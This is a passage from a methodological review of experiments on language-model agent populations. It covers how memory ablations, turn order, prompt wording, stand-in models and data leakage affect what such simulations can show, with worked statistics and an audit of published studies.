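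This does not necessarily mean agents follow different rules when they act at different times. The agents revised their opinions about half as often as in the main experiment, so predicting "no change" was more often correct. The model also had no information about which agents would act in a given step, and each agent had about a 61% chance of not acting. Giving both versions the same number of updates per agent would remove the first difference.

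El and colleagues describe the asynchronous results as similar to the main ones in how the models ranked as predictors. They refitted the statistical model to the asynchronous data, so they did not test whether a rule learned from synchronised groups would also apply to asynchronous ones. They also do not compare how many groups reached consensus, or how many found the correct answer, under the two schedules. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether turn order changes what a group ends up believing.

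### Speaking first

Speaking order might matter more when each agent hears the others before deciding. Li, Patel and Du (2023) found an early sign of this in *PRD*, where pairs of language models discussed which of two answers to a question was better. Each model first wrote a review on its own, and then the two took turns responding. The model that led the discussion was less likely to change its opinion. Stronger models also tended to keep their opinions, so a fair test has to let each model in a pair lead.

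Because the models began with independent reviews, the researchers could see which ones changed their assessments during the discussion. But the leader both spoke first and had its review placed first in the prompt, so the review's position could matter even if the speaking order did not. An experimenter could test this by changing the order of the reviews while keeping the same speaker first.

Speaking order can also affect a larger group through an information cascade, in which agents follow earlier votes instead of their own evidence. Suppose 25 agents vote in turn on a question with two answers, and each has private evidence that is right 70% of the time. Each agent weighs its evidence against the earlier votes and follows its own evidence if the two are evenly balanced.

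The first two agents vote on their own evidence. If they agree, the third agent follows them even if its evidence points the other way, and so does every later agent. If they disagree, their votes cancel out and the next two agents are in the same position as the first two. The first two agents are both right with probability 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.09, so 58% of groups vote unanimously.

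| Outcome for 25 agents | Votes in turn | Simultaneous votes |
|---|---|---|
| Majority is right | 84% | 98% |
| Vote is unanimous | 58% | About 0.01% |

Voting in turn makes agents agree more, but the result draws on less of their evidence, since a unanimous vote may rest on the evidence of only two agents. However, the calculation assumes that the agents' evidence is independent. Copies of one language model often make the same mistakes, so they may also agree when they vote simultaneously. To detect a cascade, an experimenter needs to compare sequential voting in a random order with a condition in which agents answer independently.

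In *NomicLaw*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) examined whether moving first helps an agent in a game about making laws. In each of five rounds, every agent proposed a rule for a dilemma such as a self-driving car accident, gave reasons for it and voted for one proposal, possibly its own. A winning proposal earned 10 points. Some groups had five copies of the same model, and others had ten different models.

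The first proposer's rule prevailed in 25% of runs in the same-model groups of five and 12% in the mixed groups of ten. Hota and Jokinen conclude that sharing a model strengthens the advantage of moving first and that diversity weakens it. But group size can account for almost the entire difference. If every proposal were equally likely to win, the first would win 20% of the time in a group of five and 10% in a group of ten, and the observed rates are 1.25 and 1.2 times those values.

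The apparent advantage may be due to chance. In the 40 same-model runs, a 25% win rate is ten wins, compared with eight expected by chance. In the 24 mixed runs, 12% is about three wins, compared with 2.4 expected by chance. These chance rates are slightly too high, though, because some votes have no winner. A quarter of the mixed groups' rounds ended undecided, which would lower their chance rate from 10% to 7.5%. Same-model groups also had undecided votes, particularly those running Llama 2, whose agents voted for themselves 87% of the time.

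Group size can strongly affect such comparisons, as another result in the same paper shows. Hota and Jokinen report that agents used 25% of all possible voting links in same-model groups and 11% in mixed groups, and interpret this as denser support among copies. But each agent casts one vote, so a group of five always uses 5 of 20 possible links (25%) and a group of ten always uses 10 of 90 (11%), regardless of whom the agents support.

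It is also unclear what moving first means in this game, because every agent is supposed to propose a rule independently in every round. If agents don't see one another's proposals until the vote, the first proposer may just be the one listed first. In a mixed group, it may also always be the same model. DeepSeek-R1 won 17.5% of rounds and Llama 3 less than 1%, so if the order is fixed, a model's advantage could be mistaken for an effect of its position. Using groups of ten copies of one model, with a new random order in each run, would separate the effects of group size, model and position.

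In Parfenova and colleagues' annotation study, which randomised only the first speaker, agents' labels became more alike as they talked. For one prompt, the average word overlap in groups of five was 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1 after one round of discussion and 0.72 after four. The researchers measured influence by comparing each model's label with the labels the others had given in the previous round. By this measure, Llama 3.3 became more influential midway through the discussions.

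Such similarity does not show who persuaded whom, because all the agents were labelling the same comment and repeated revision might have brought their labels closer together without any discussion. The labels each agent wrote before the discussion provide a baseline but do not rule this out. A control group could test for it by having agents revise their labels alone for the same number of rounds, like the copies in Zheng and colleagues' experiment that only wrote notes to themselves. Testing Llama 3.3's apparent influence would also require fully shuffling the order of speakers.

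## What a changed or unchanged outcome proves about the mechanism

In *DPBench*, Gemini's agents deadlocked in 90% of runs when they moved simultaneously and in none when they took turns. The obvious conclusion is that these agents needed simultaneous moves to deadlock. It follows only if four things are true:

1. The part was at work in the baseline, and the altered version really lacked it.
2. The outcome occurred in the baseline and vanished, or nearly vanished, in the altered version.
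3. The difference is too large to be due to chance.
4. The two versions differed in nothing else that could affect the outcome.

A changed or unchanged outcome supports a conclusion only about the model, prompt and group size tested. Claude agents deadlocked in 60% of runs even though they took turns. In the Gemini runs, turn-taking may not have been the only difference, because agents that took turns may have made only a fifth as many decisions as those that didn't.

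*Agentopia on a Consumer GPU* (2026) describes a test in which agents lived through 52 simulated weeks without long-term memory and none of them died. The memory folders were empty afterwards, which confirms that the program had switched the memory off. But there was no matched run with memory, so the result cannot show what memory changes, as the paper acknowledges.

Differences between versions can also come from outside the program. Son and colleagues ran the version with memory first in all eight of their comparisons, while their servers slowed by a factor of about 3.5 over several days. The system gave up on 20 questions without memory and on one with it. They can't tell from their records whether the missing memory or the later start caused this difference. Alternating which version ran first would have separated the two effects.

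### Needed, sufficient and contributing

Removing a part of the mechanism tests whether it is needed, meaning that the outcome cannot occur without it in a given setting. Adding a part to a setting tests whether it is sufficient, meaning that the addition is enough to produce the outcome. A part contributes if it makes the outcome more likely. Simultaneous moves were not sufficient for deadlock, since agents that chose at random moved simultaneously and deadlocked in only 13% of runs.

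Most results in simulated populations are percentages, which makes it harder to say whether a mechanism is needed. Suppose a population reaches consensus in 90% of runs with memory and 50% without. Memory makes consensus more likely, but it is not strictly necessary, because half the runs without it still reach consensus.

Memory may have been decisive in some runs even if agents sometimes succeed without it. In a hypothetical experiment, 100 runs with memory are each repeated without it, using the same random draws. Ten runs fail with memory and 50 fail without it. If all 10 runs that fail with memory also fail without it, memory made the difference in 40 runs. If none of them do, it made the difference in 50. Memory was therefore decisive in between 44% and 56% of the 90 runs that succeeded with it, and the two success rates alone cannot narrow this range.

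### Details the model fills in

Changing one line of a prompt can change what the model assumes about everything the prompt leaves out. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2023) demonstrated this with simulated shoppers. GPT-4o-mini decided whether to buy each of 40 grocery products at 11 prices, from zero to twice the usual price.

The researchers also asked the model to fill in details that the prompt did not mention. When the current price was higher, the model gave higher prices for the customer's last purchase and for a competing product, and a later expiry date. The experiment was supposed to change only the price, but it also changed what the model assumed about these other details. In a survey of nearly 1,000 people, purchases fell as prices rose, whereas the simulated purchases first rose and then fell.

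Gui and Toubia trace the problem to an ambiguous question. A prompt that states a price could mean that an experimenter set the price or that the price happened to be at that level. The customer's behavior is written P(Y | do(D)) in the first case and P(Y | D) in the second. The two can differ because, in ordinary data, an unusually high price often comes with other differences. A better model cannot solve this, because it would still receive the same prompt in both cases.

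The same problem arises when an agent guesses at a missing history. It might assume that it has just met its partner or that the game will be short, and either assumption could make it less cooperative. The prompts in *The Memory Curse* removed the ambiguity about the game's length by giving the probability of another round.

Trying to fix this by adding details to the prompt can distort the decision. When Gui and Toubia specified the price of a competing drink, the simulated shoppers bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than its rival. In another test, they increased the number of personal characteristics in the prompt from 14 to 30. The predictions improved at first and then got worse.

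They prefer to tell the model about the experiment, including the range from which the price is randomly drawn. This improved accuracy for every GPT model they tested, by 1% to over 60%. But the new prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert who predicts customers' behaviour, so the improvement may not come entirely from revealing the design. The remedy is also hard to apply to simulated populations, because their agents have to play the game themselves, and a player who knows that an experimenter deleted its memory at random is in a different situation from one who simply has no memory.

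*The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem as a change in who takes part. Let *L* be the characteristics stated in the prompt, *X* all the characteristics of the simulated person and *A* the treatment. In a randomised trial, both groups come from the same population, P(X | L). A language model reads the treatment before it answers, so it effectively draws the simulated person from P(X | A, L), which can differ between treatments. For example, if the treatment is a conversation with a technical fitness coach, the model may simulate a user who is a serious athlete.

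To detect this, Lin and colleagues ask the simulated users about characteristics that the treatment could not change in a real person, such as race or citizenship. They write $q_1(z)$ and $q_0(z)$ for the shares of users who give answer *z* under the two treatments, and measure how far apart these shares are with the total variation distance,

$$\mathrm{TVD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{z}\left|q_1(z) - q_0(z)\right|$$

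If every user reports one of two parties, and the share reporting the first party is 30% under one treatment and 45% under the other, the value is 0.15. Even when the treatments have the same effect, chance tends to make the value slightly higher than zero. Many of the tests found substantial differences, although two of the smaller models showed very little difference in a test about film recommendations.

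The researchers then asked the simulated users for further characteristics and wrote the same answers into the prompts for both treatments. Characteristics closely related to the question often reduced the difference between treatments. Generic characteristics such as income and education increased the difference at first for several models. GPT-OSS-20B barely improved in the conversation tests.

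A memory experiment could include a similar check. The researcher could ask agents with and without a record of past moves how long they expect the game to last, using separate calls whose answers never enter the simulation. If both versions of the prompt give the same information about the game's length but the answers differ, deleting the record has changed more than the agents' knowledge of past moves.

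How much the model's assumptions matter depends on the question. An engineer who wants to know whether deleting memory prevents deadlocks can count them as part of the effect. But they are a source of error for a researcher who wants to explain the effect by the loss of particular facts, or to apply it to people.

### Parts that compensate and parts that everything needs

An outcome can survive the deletion of one part because another part takes over. *RecMem* (2026) describes a single agent with three memory stores, which hold the raw conversation, summaries of episodes and extracted facts. On a test about long conversations, the agent scored 81.1 with all three stores, 79.9 without the summaries, 70.6 without the facts and 51.9 without the raw conversation.

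The loss of about one point shows what the summaries add when the other two stores are present. It does not show that the summaries are useless, because the agent could find much of the same information elsewhere. Testing each store alone would show how much the summaries contribute by themselves.

Removing a cause could leave the outcome unchanged because the population compensates for the loss. Suppose agents can keep a convention going through either their private records or a shared noticeboard. Deleting either one alone changes nothing, but deleting both would make the convention collapse. A researcher who tries only the single deletions will wrongly conclude that the convention does not depend on memory.

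The opposite mistake is to treat something that all behaviour depends on as the explanation for one outcome. If the prompt in the letter game no longer listed the allowed letters, many replies would be invalid and agreement would collapse. The agents need the list, but that explains little about how a population chooses between letters.

Memory can play a similar role when agents need their notes to do the task at all. A researcher can check this by measuring something the deletion should not affect, such as the share of valid replies or the agent's performance when it plays alone. In Fish and colleagues' single-seller market, which served as such a check, deleting both files made the agent worse at finding the best price. Memory sanitisation is more selective than deletion because it leaves the agent with a history of the usual form and length.

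### Two changes at once

The effect of changing one setting can also depend on another. In this invented example, a researcher varies both memory and turn order and records how often the population reaches consensus.

| | Fixed order | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| With memory | 90% | 55% |
| Without memory | 50% | 45% |

Memory raises the consensus rate by 40 percentage points when the order is fixed and by 10 when it is random, or by 25 on average. A fixed order raises it by 35 points with memory and by 5 without, or by 20 on average. The interaction effect is the difference between the two effects of memory:

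$$(90 - 50) - (55 - 45) = 30$$

The two effects of turn order also differ by 30 points (35 − 5). The 90% in the top left is therefore the 45% in the bottom right plus 10 points from memory, 5 from the fixed order and 30 that appear only when both are present.

Suppose the researcher makes only one change at a time, from a baseline with memory and a fixed turn order. Deleting memory lowers the share of runs that reach consensus by 40 percentage points, and randomising the order lowers it by 35. If these drops added up, making both changes would leave 15% of runs with consensus, but the true figure is 45%. The researcher also couldn't tell that most of each drop comes from breaking the same combination of memory and fixed order.

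Another research group, whose baseline uses a random order, would find that memory makes a difference of only 10 points. The two groups would seem to disagree even though both had measured correctly. A second setting can even reverse an effect. In Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's networks, longer memory sped up settling in one type of network and slowed it in the other.

Detecting an interaction takes many runs because the estimate combines the uncertainty of all four conditions. With 20 runs per condition, the 95% interval around the 30-point interaction would extend from about −10 to +70. The researcher would need about 73 runs per condition, or 292 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of that size.

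An apparent interaction can also arise because percentages cannot exceed 100. If memory raises consensus from 50% to 90% in one setting and from 90% to 98.8% in another, the gains are 40 and 8.8 points, but memory multiplies the odds of consensus by 9 in both. The interaction in the invented table does not depend on the choice of scale, because memory multiplies the odds by 9 with a fixed turn order and by about 1.5 with a random one.

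### When the outcome does not change

In *DPBench*'s memory test, memory made no detectable difference to how often Gemini's agents deadlocked. The deadlock rate was 90% without memory, 85% with a window of three time steps, and 80% with that window plus one round of messages. Each version with memory had only 20 runs, so these results are compatible with quite different effects. For the three-step window alone, the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of about 27 percentage points to a rise of about 13.

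Researchers can calculate in advance how many runs they need. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from $p_1$ to $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, each condition needs about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

runs. For a fall from 90% to 70%, this gives 7.84 × 0.30 / 0.04, or about 60. The table also shows how likely an experiment with 20 runs per condition would be to detect each fall.

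| True change in deadlock rate | Runs needed per condition | Chance of detection with 20 runs per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 90% to 80% | About 200 | 14% |
| 90% to 70% | About 60 | 37% |
| 90% to 50% | About 17 | 87% |

If memory prevented a fifth of all deadlocks, an experiment the size of the memory test would fail to detect the effect more often than not. The test's baseline had 30 runs, which raises the chance of detection only from 37% to about 40%.

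The researchers write that they are not claiming memory cannot help, but elsewhere they make the stronger claim that negotiation over several rounds matters and access to past states does not. The data support part of this claim. Three rounds of messages reduced deadlock to 0%, with an interval up to 16%, while the interval for the three-step memory window starts at 64%. Memory clearly worked less well than three rounds of messages, but it may still have had a moderate effect.

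The test may also have given memory little chance to help. If all five agents pick up the fork on the same side in the first time step, the run ends before they have any past to remember. Even in longer runs, agents that reason alike and remember similar events may keep making the same choice. Counting only the runs that last beyond the first few steps could bias the comparison, because memory could affect which runs those are. Letting agents continue after a deadlock would give them a chance to learn from it.

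Son and colleagues show that a precise null result can prove little. Across eight comparisons with 100 questions per version, their memory store changed accuracy by 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1, with an interval from −0.011 to +0.046. This rules out a large average gain on their tests. But each question came with its own evidence, and the researchers had to empty the store between versions so that the system could not look up its earlier answers. The store therefore held only other, mostly unrelated questions from the same run.

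The store contained something similar enough to retrieve for only 24% of questions. On these 138 questions, the estimated effect was −0.012, with a wider interval of −0.073 to +0.046. The design almost guaranteed a null result, and asking more questions of the same kind would not have changed that. A fairer test would use tasks where earlier experience helps later, as in a repeated game.

### Checking the steps in between

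When an outcome does change, the comparison still leaves open how the change came about. Liu and colleagues, who simulated the residential block, developed a method called RePair that also examines the steps in between:

1. Build a baseline in which the relevant actions occur and the outcome has room to move in both directions, and then leave it unchanged.
2. Express each proposed mechanism as a sentence in the agents' prompts, and register in advance whether it should raise or lower the outcome.
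3. Compare runs with and without the sentence, keeping the model, the other text, the starting conditions and any schedule of interactions the same.
4. Read the record of the agents' actions to see whether they behaved as the mechanism predicts.

The first step prevents some misleading null results. If nobody moves in the baseline, a sentence that discourages moving will seem to have no effect. When households could take as many actions as they liked, they mostly chatted and followed their routines, and decisions to move appeared in one of six test runs. When they had to pick a single action, such decisions appeared in all six.

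Liu and colleagues tested 23 sentences in four simulated worlds. For 12 of them, the 90% interval lay entirely on the predicted side of zero, whereas chance alone would produce about one such result. At least one of the other 11 still changed the agents' behaviour. This sentence, about being willing to pay to make a point, was meant to make agents punish free-riders and so sustain cooperation. It added 15.6 punishments per run to a baseline of 6.7, but the agents contributed slightly less often.

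One simulated world was designed to test whether cooperation spreads from person to person. Sixteen agents sat at four tables and chose how many of their 20 credits to contribute to a shared pot. They changed tables after each of five periods, and no two agents shared a table twice. Between periods, each agent saw what the others at its previous table had contributed.

One sentence told agents that they tended to do what the people around them were doing. Average contributions rose as predicted, by 1.76 credits from a baseline of 5.93. But in the first period, before any agent had seen another's contribution, agents given the sentence contributed 7.3 credits, compared with 5.7 in the baseline. Imitation could not have caused this 1.6-credit difference. The sentence may have made the agents more generous.

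A sentence meant to encourage slacking lowered contributions by 1.2 credits in the first period and by an average of 1.80 over all five. The effect grew over time, possibly because agents influenced one another, but they could also have become less generous on their own.

A researcher could separate these explanations by running the game with and without the sentence, and with and without the information about others' contributions. If the sentence works through imitation, it should have a larger effect when agents can see what others gave. That difference is an interaction effect, and hiding the information amounts to a memory ablation.

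Liu and colleagues warn that even a record of actions that fits the proposed mechanism does not prove that the mechanism was necessary. Agents might imitate one another while raising their contributions for some other reason.

### Simple stand-ins for agents

Another test replaces the language model with a much simpler rule and checks whether the outcome still appears. If it does, the rule is sufficient to produce it. In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) applied this test to EconAgent, a simulated economy in which each household decides every month whether to work and how much to spend. Itkin rebuilt the economy and gave every household a 12-parameter rule that can be fitted to a language model's decisions.

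EconAgent's developers had reported that it reproduces Okun's law, which links higher unemployment to lower output, with a correlation of −0.918. When Itkin replaced the households' decision to work with a coin toss, the correlation was −0.998. Output in this economy depends almost entirely on how many households work, so the pattern appears however they make that decision. It would also appear after a memory ablation, so that test could not show whether memory matters. Running agents that choose at random is therefore a useful first check on any collective outcome.

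The second pattern, the Phillips curve, links higher unemployment to lower inflation. The published correlation was −0.619, which coin tosses do not explain. Stand-ins fitted to households that work more when prices rise produced −0.569, while those fitted to households without this tendency produced practically no relationship. In the rebuilt economy, the tendency was enough to generate the curve. Itkin also tested other possible causes. One based on spending could reach only about −0.43, so it could not explain the pattern's full strength by itself.

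Itkin then fitted stand-ins to real decisions by a DeepSeek model, varying whether the model reasoned before deciding and whether the prompt described inflation in plain or dramatic language. The table shows the resulting correlations.

| | Plain wording | Dramatic wording |
|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | −0.43 | +0.04 |
| With reasoning | −0.73 | −0.66 |

The table supports a narrower claim than Itkin's conclusion that reasoning, not wording, drives the Phillips curve. With plain wording, the curve appears even without reasoning, so reasoning strengthens it but is not needed. Wording makes little difference when the model reasons, but shifts the correlation by 0.47 when it does not. Reasoning shifts the correlation by 0.30 with plain wording and by 0.70 with dramatic wording, so the effect of each setting depends on the other.

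A stand-in that reproduces the original agents' pattern does not reveal how those agents reached their decisions. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Carl Craver. Two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers, but most people do not multiply that way.

According to Itkin, a stand-in that treats the population as copies of one average agent works well when all agents react to the same number, such as the inflation rate. The error then shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ as the number of agents *N* grows. If agents react to their own neighbours or communities, part of the error remains however large the population is. So if such a stand-in fails, the reason may be only that it left out the network of connections between agents.

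A learned stand-in for the language model cannot replace a memory ablation. *APS* (2026) notes that such a stand-in generally needs new training data when the language model, the prompt format or the population changes. Deleting the agents' memory record changes the prompt, so a stand-in fitted to agents with memory may not predict what they would do without it. The researcher has to query the language model again with the memory removed.

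A stand-in model that predicts individual agents well can still get the group wrong, because its errors feed into its next predictions. Itkin (2026), in *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, examined this using 9,455 simulated discussions from El and colleagues. Including neighbours' opinions improved predictions of individual agents in all 16 settings, but whether it improved forecasts of the group depended on the questions and networks used for testing.

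Past opinions can improve a prediction even when the agents remember nothing. Itkin's forecasting models used only whether an agent agreed or disagreed overall, so they could not distinguish a firm supporter from a hesitant one. If one of the two had changed its opinion in the previous round, that history would help a researcher guess which was hesitant, even if the agent's prompt contained no history. In Itkin's later tests with Qwen agents, adding past opinions improved forecasts made after three observed rounds. This improvement does not show that the agents use the history. To test that, a researcher has to change what the agents see and run them again.

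## Results that depend on wording, on the model or on recognising the experiment

Rerunning the agents with a changed memory shows the effect of that change for one prompt and one model. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested how much such results depend on the prompt and the model. Two copies of a model played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with 30 runs for each version of the prompt. The prompt described each agent as a strategic player that wants to maximise its long-term payoff and looks for patterns to exploit.

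GPT-5.2 agents that read this description as a bulleted list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than agents that read it as a short paragraph. The drop was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek V3.2. In *The Memory Curse*, average cooperation fell by 27 points when the memory window grew from 2 to 80 rounds, so a change of layout can affect cooperation more than a large change in memory.

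### A paragraph, a list and a table

In October 2026 the same researchers published a fuller analysis, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, which includes results for a third layout, a two-column table. The numbers below are percentage-point changes in cooperation compared with the paragraph layout.

| Model | Bulleted list | Table |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 | −1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 | −14.3 |
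| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 | −36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.3 | −7.7 |

The versions differ slightly in wording as well as layout. In the paragraph, "staying competitive" appears in passing at the end, while the list makes it a separate instruction, "Stay strategic and competitive". The table includes the same instruction, but GPT-5.2 agents given the table still cooperated about 97% of the time. The wording alone therefore cannot explain why GPT-5.2's cooperation collapsed with the list. Either the layout or the labels that the table adds to each line must also matter. Gemini's cooperation fell equally with the list and the table, so their shared wording may be the cause for that model.

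A test with a single agent would not have shown much of this. Ye and colleagues also had the model play against fixed programs. Against one that always cooperates, GPT-5.2 agents with the table earned 2.00 points more per round than agents with the paragraph. Mutual cooperation earns each player 3 points and defecting against a cooperator earns 5, so the agents with the table must have defected in nearly every round and those with the paragraph in almost none. Yet two agents with the table cooperated with each other almost all the time.

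The October analysis measures this with the difference

$$A = S^{\text{copies}} - S^{\text{fixed}}$$

where $S^{\text{copies}}$ is the size of the wording effect when two copies play each other, and $S^{\text{fixed}}$ is its average size against four fixed programs. For GPT-5.2, replacing the paragraph with the list had an effect of 0.271 against the programs and 0.752 between copies. Replacing it with the table had an effect of 0.589 against the programs and only 0.012 between copies. Interaction can therefore magnify a wording effect or hide it.

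### How much the memory tests covered

In the same game, Ye and colleagues presented past rounds in the prompt as a table or as sentences, with or without summary statistics. The format made little difference. In the October figures, the largest gap between any two formats was 6.2 points for GPT-5.2, 2.7 for Claude and 1.0 for DeepSeek. It was 13.8 for Gemini, but chance could explain that gap.

Every format contained the full history, so the test did not measure the effect of agents remembering less. The researchers also ran it only with the paragraph persona, which had produced 98.2% cooperation from GPT-5.2 in the persona test. Agents that cooperate this much have hardly any defections in their records, which leaves little for a change of format to affect. Format might matter more to agents with the bulleted persona, whose histories would include both cooperation and defection.

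A second simulation, which varied the length of memory, placed 100 agents on a social network for 15 rounds. They could post, repost, reply or stay silent on whether governments should regulate advanced AI. The researchers measured stance assortativity, which is 0 if agents interact with their own side no more than expected by chance and 1 if they interact only with their own side. In the May paper, extending GPT-5.2's memory from two rounds to four had no significant effect. Ye and colleagues describe this result as "not proof of robustness".

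The October analysis supports that caution. This table shows how four changes affected stance assortativity.

| Change | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of 4 rounds instead of 2 | −0.009 | +0.063 | +0.080 | +0.092 |
| 50% chance of acting each round instead of 30% | +0.068 | +0.103 | +0.108 | +0.107 |
| Up to 10 posts shown instead of 5 | +0.001 | +0.010 | +0.015 | +0.008 |
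| Persona in prose instead of bullets | −0.194 | −0.002 | −0.035 | −0.023 |

The longer memory made agents keep more to their own side with three of the four models, all except GPT-5.2. A researcher who used only GPT-5.2 would conclude that the persona's layout matters and memory does not, and one who used only Claude would conclude the opposite.

The findings differed between the two papers even with the same model. In the May paper, showing GPT-5.2 agents more posts raised assortativity from 0.247 to 0.277, while a higher chance of acting had no significant effect. In the October paper, the effect of showing more posts was close to zero, with a 95% interval from −0.018 to 0.021, and a higher chance of acting had a clear effect. The October analysis compares runs that share a seed, which helps to detect small differences but does not explain why the earlier effect disappeared. The May paper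 did not adjust its p-values for the number of comparisons, so the effect it found may have been a chance result.

More runs would not show whether memory polarises opinions, because the researchers fixed every agent's opinion for the whole simulation. Memory could influence whom an agent replied to but not what it believed. No version removed memory entirely, so the results also do not show whether the clustering would occur without it.

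### Changing the situation or only its description

To organise such tests, Ye and colleagues propose TRAILS (Taxonomy for Robustness Audits In LLM Simulations). It separates design changes, which alter the simulated situation, from representation changes, which alter only how the prompt presents it. Changing which agents are connected on the network is a design change. Rewriting a persona as a list is a representation change, and a finding about social life should not depend on it.

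The taxonomy includes memory and turn order under both design and representation. Keeping only the latest few interactions counts as design, but changing the context window, for example by showing the last three turns instead of the full history, counts as representation. Turn order is part of the design under "interaction protocol", but "which agent speaks first" is an example of representation.

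To classify most of these cases, it is enough to ask whether an agent could work out the same facts from both versions. A history in sentences and a history in a table contain the same facts, so switching between them changes only the description. An agent with a shorter memory window has lost facts, so memory length is part of the experiment's design. Memory sanitisation is too, because it changes what the agent believes has happened.

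Turn order is part of the experimental design if it affects what agents know or who gets a scarce resource. If moves are simultaneous and no agent has priority, the order in which the program calls the agents is only a software detail. Ye and colleagues shuffled this order in the Prisoner's Dilemma as a precaution. The order in which the next prompt lists the agents' replies is part of the description, but a model may still react to it, as with the personas.

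The researchers also ask whether the changed part has a counterpart in the theory or the human behaviour under study. If it does, a different result shows where the claim holds; otherwise, it shows that the claim depends on the software. They acknowledge that this classification depends on the claim. For their echo-chamber simulation, they treat memory length as having no counterpart, which would be wrong for a study of how remembering affects a group, because the claim there is about memory.

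For a memory ablation, this means repeating the whole comparison under several wordings. For example, a persona written in bullet points might cause defections that a long memory then preserves. The effect of memory would then depend on the persona's layout. Ye and colleagues changed one part at a time, so their results can't show whether this happens.

The instructions about memory should be tested in the same way. Ashery and colleagues tell agents in the prompt that examining the history explicitly is important. Deleting that sentence while keeping the record would show how much of memory's effect depends on an instruction to use it.

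### A game that models may already know

Wording can also let agents recognise the experiment they are in. Barrie and Törnberg (2025) argue in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* that this undermines the letter game. Research on coordination games is probably in the models' training data. If a population settles on one letter, its members might be developing a convention or reproducing what that research describes, and the outcome would look the same.

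Barrie and Törnberg gave 14 models the rules of the game and asked each one ten times whether the set-up resembled a known theory, what the best move was after a success and how the game would end. Most models recognised a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Fewer, though still many, predicted that play would converge on one option.

The questions made recognition easier than it would be for an agent in the game, because they were directly about theories in social science, while a playing agent only has to choose a letter. A model that can name a game when asked also may not use that knowledge when it plays.

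Ashery and colleagues used a similar test to argue the opposite in their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*. They asked each model five times whether it was playing against one opponent or a whole population, and every answer was one opponent. The models' prediction of convergence therefore seems to be about two players who meet repeatedly. If every agent stuck to its first successful letter, as some models recommended, different pairs would stick to different letters and the population would never agree.

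This argument is good against strict repetition but weaker against a more flexible rule of repeating a letter after a match and switching to the partner's letter after a mismatch, which a model could also have learned in training. Llama 3.1 agents behaved almost exactly this way after their first meeting. A rule about two players can produce agreement in a whole population if partners keep changing, even when the agents have no information that a population exists.

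The reply also argues that the theory of coordination games gives no reason to prefer M to Q, and that the winning letter differs between models. A committed minority can also overturn an established convention, and Llama 3.1 populations sometimes abandoned one without any such minority, which agents merely following the textbook advice to keep a successful choice would not do. These results count strongly against the idea that the agents were repeating a memorised outcome. They do not rule out the influence of training, because a preference for M presumably comes from training too, if not from papers about coordination.

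Barrie and Törnberg also object that the program makes agreement trivial. As they read the code, it cuts an agent's list of words to the matched one after each success, as in the classic naming game. Ashery and colleagues defend this rule as a standard part of the game. They add that it acts on pairs of agents and treats all words alike, so it explains neither the collective bias nor the success of minorities. The prompt that Barrie and Törnberg reproduce offers every option, not a shortened list, and shows past failures as well as successes.

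### What a memory or order change could settle

The objection about the shortened list is the easiest to test. An experimenter can save the exact prompts an agent receives before and after a match and check whether anything changed besides the new line in the record. The experimenter can also plant a false memory. Llama 3.1 agents that remembered only successes with Q still moved to M, which they could not have done if a program had forced them to repeat their last success.

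Deleting the record does not help settle the dispute over whether agents learned "repeat after a success" from game theory in their training data or worked it out for themselves. Either way, an agent needs to know whether its last choice succeeded, so without a record agents cannot coordinate on a letter unless the model already favours one.

Changing who meets whom is more useful, since it can be done without changing any instruction in the prompt. Suppose 24 agents play the letter game with ten equally attractive letters, and each keeps the same partner throughout. Each of the 12 pairs would settle on a letter independently, and the chance of all 12 settling on the same one would be 1 in 10¹¹. With random partners, the whole population normally agrees on one letter. The agents have the same reasons to recognise the game in both versions, so recognition cannot explain the difference.

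Passaro and colleagues came close to this experiment when they reshuffled the links in their networks. This stopped populations of Llama agents from agreeing on "old" or "young", although the agents responded to each record exactly as before. The pattern of meetings therefore caused the change, whatever the model knew about coordination games.

Such tests can show that a collective outcome depends on interaction, but not where an agent's own rule came from, so that part of Barrie and Törnberg's objection remains. Ashery and colleagues concede that it is difficult to test conclusively whether a prompt overrides a model's prior knowledge. Barrie and Törnberg suggest inventing a game that no model can have seen, but point out that it would also have to represent human behaviour that researchers care about. They add that studies of people have a similar problem, because economics students are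 more likely than others to reach the equilibrium in coordination games.

### An audit of 576 simulations

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) examines how common these problems are. The researchers searched four databases for simulations of social behaviour with language-model agents and found 576 studies in 350 papers from December 2022 to May 2026. They judged each study by six principles, whose initials spell PIMMUR.

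| Principle | Requirement | Studies that meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, personality, values or role | 85.4% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to one another, not to figures supplied by the researcher | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents keep information from earlier rounds | 83.5% |
| Minimal control | The prompt does not push agents towards the expected result | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | The agents' model cannot tell what the experiment is about | 37.7% |
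| Realism | The researchers compare the results with data about real people | 36.1% |

The percentages leave out studies that did not report enough to judge. About 525 studies (91.1%) broke at least one principle, and 14 met all six. About 37 others broke none of the principles the auditors could check, but did not report enough to judge the rest. In a pilot review, 35 of 39 papers (89.7%) broke at least one.

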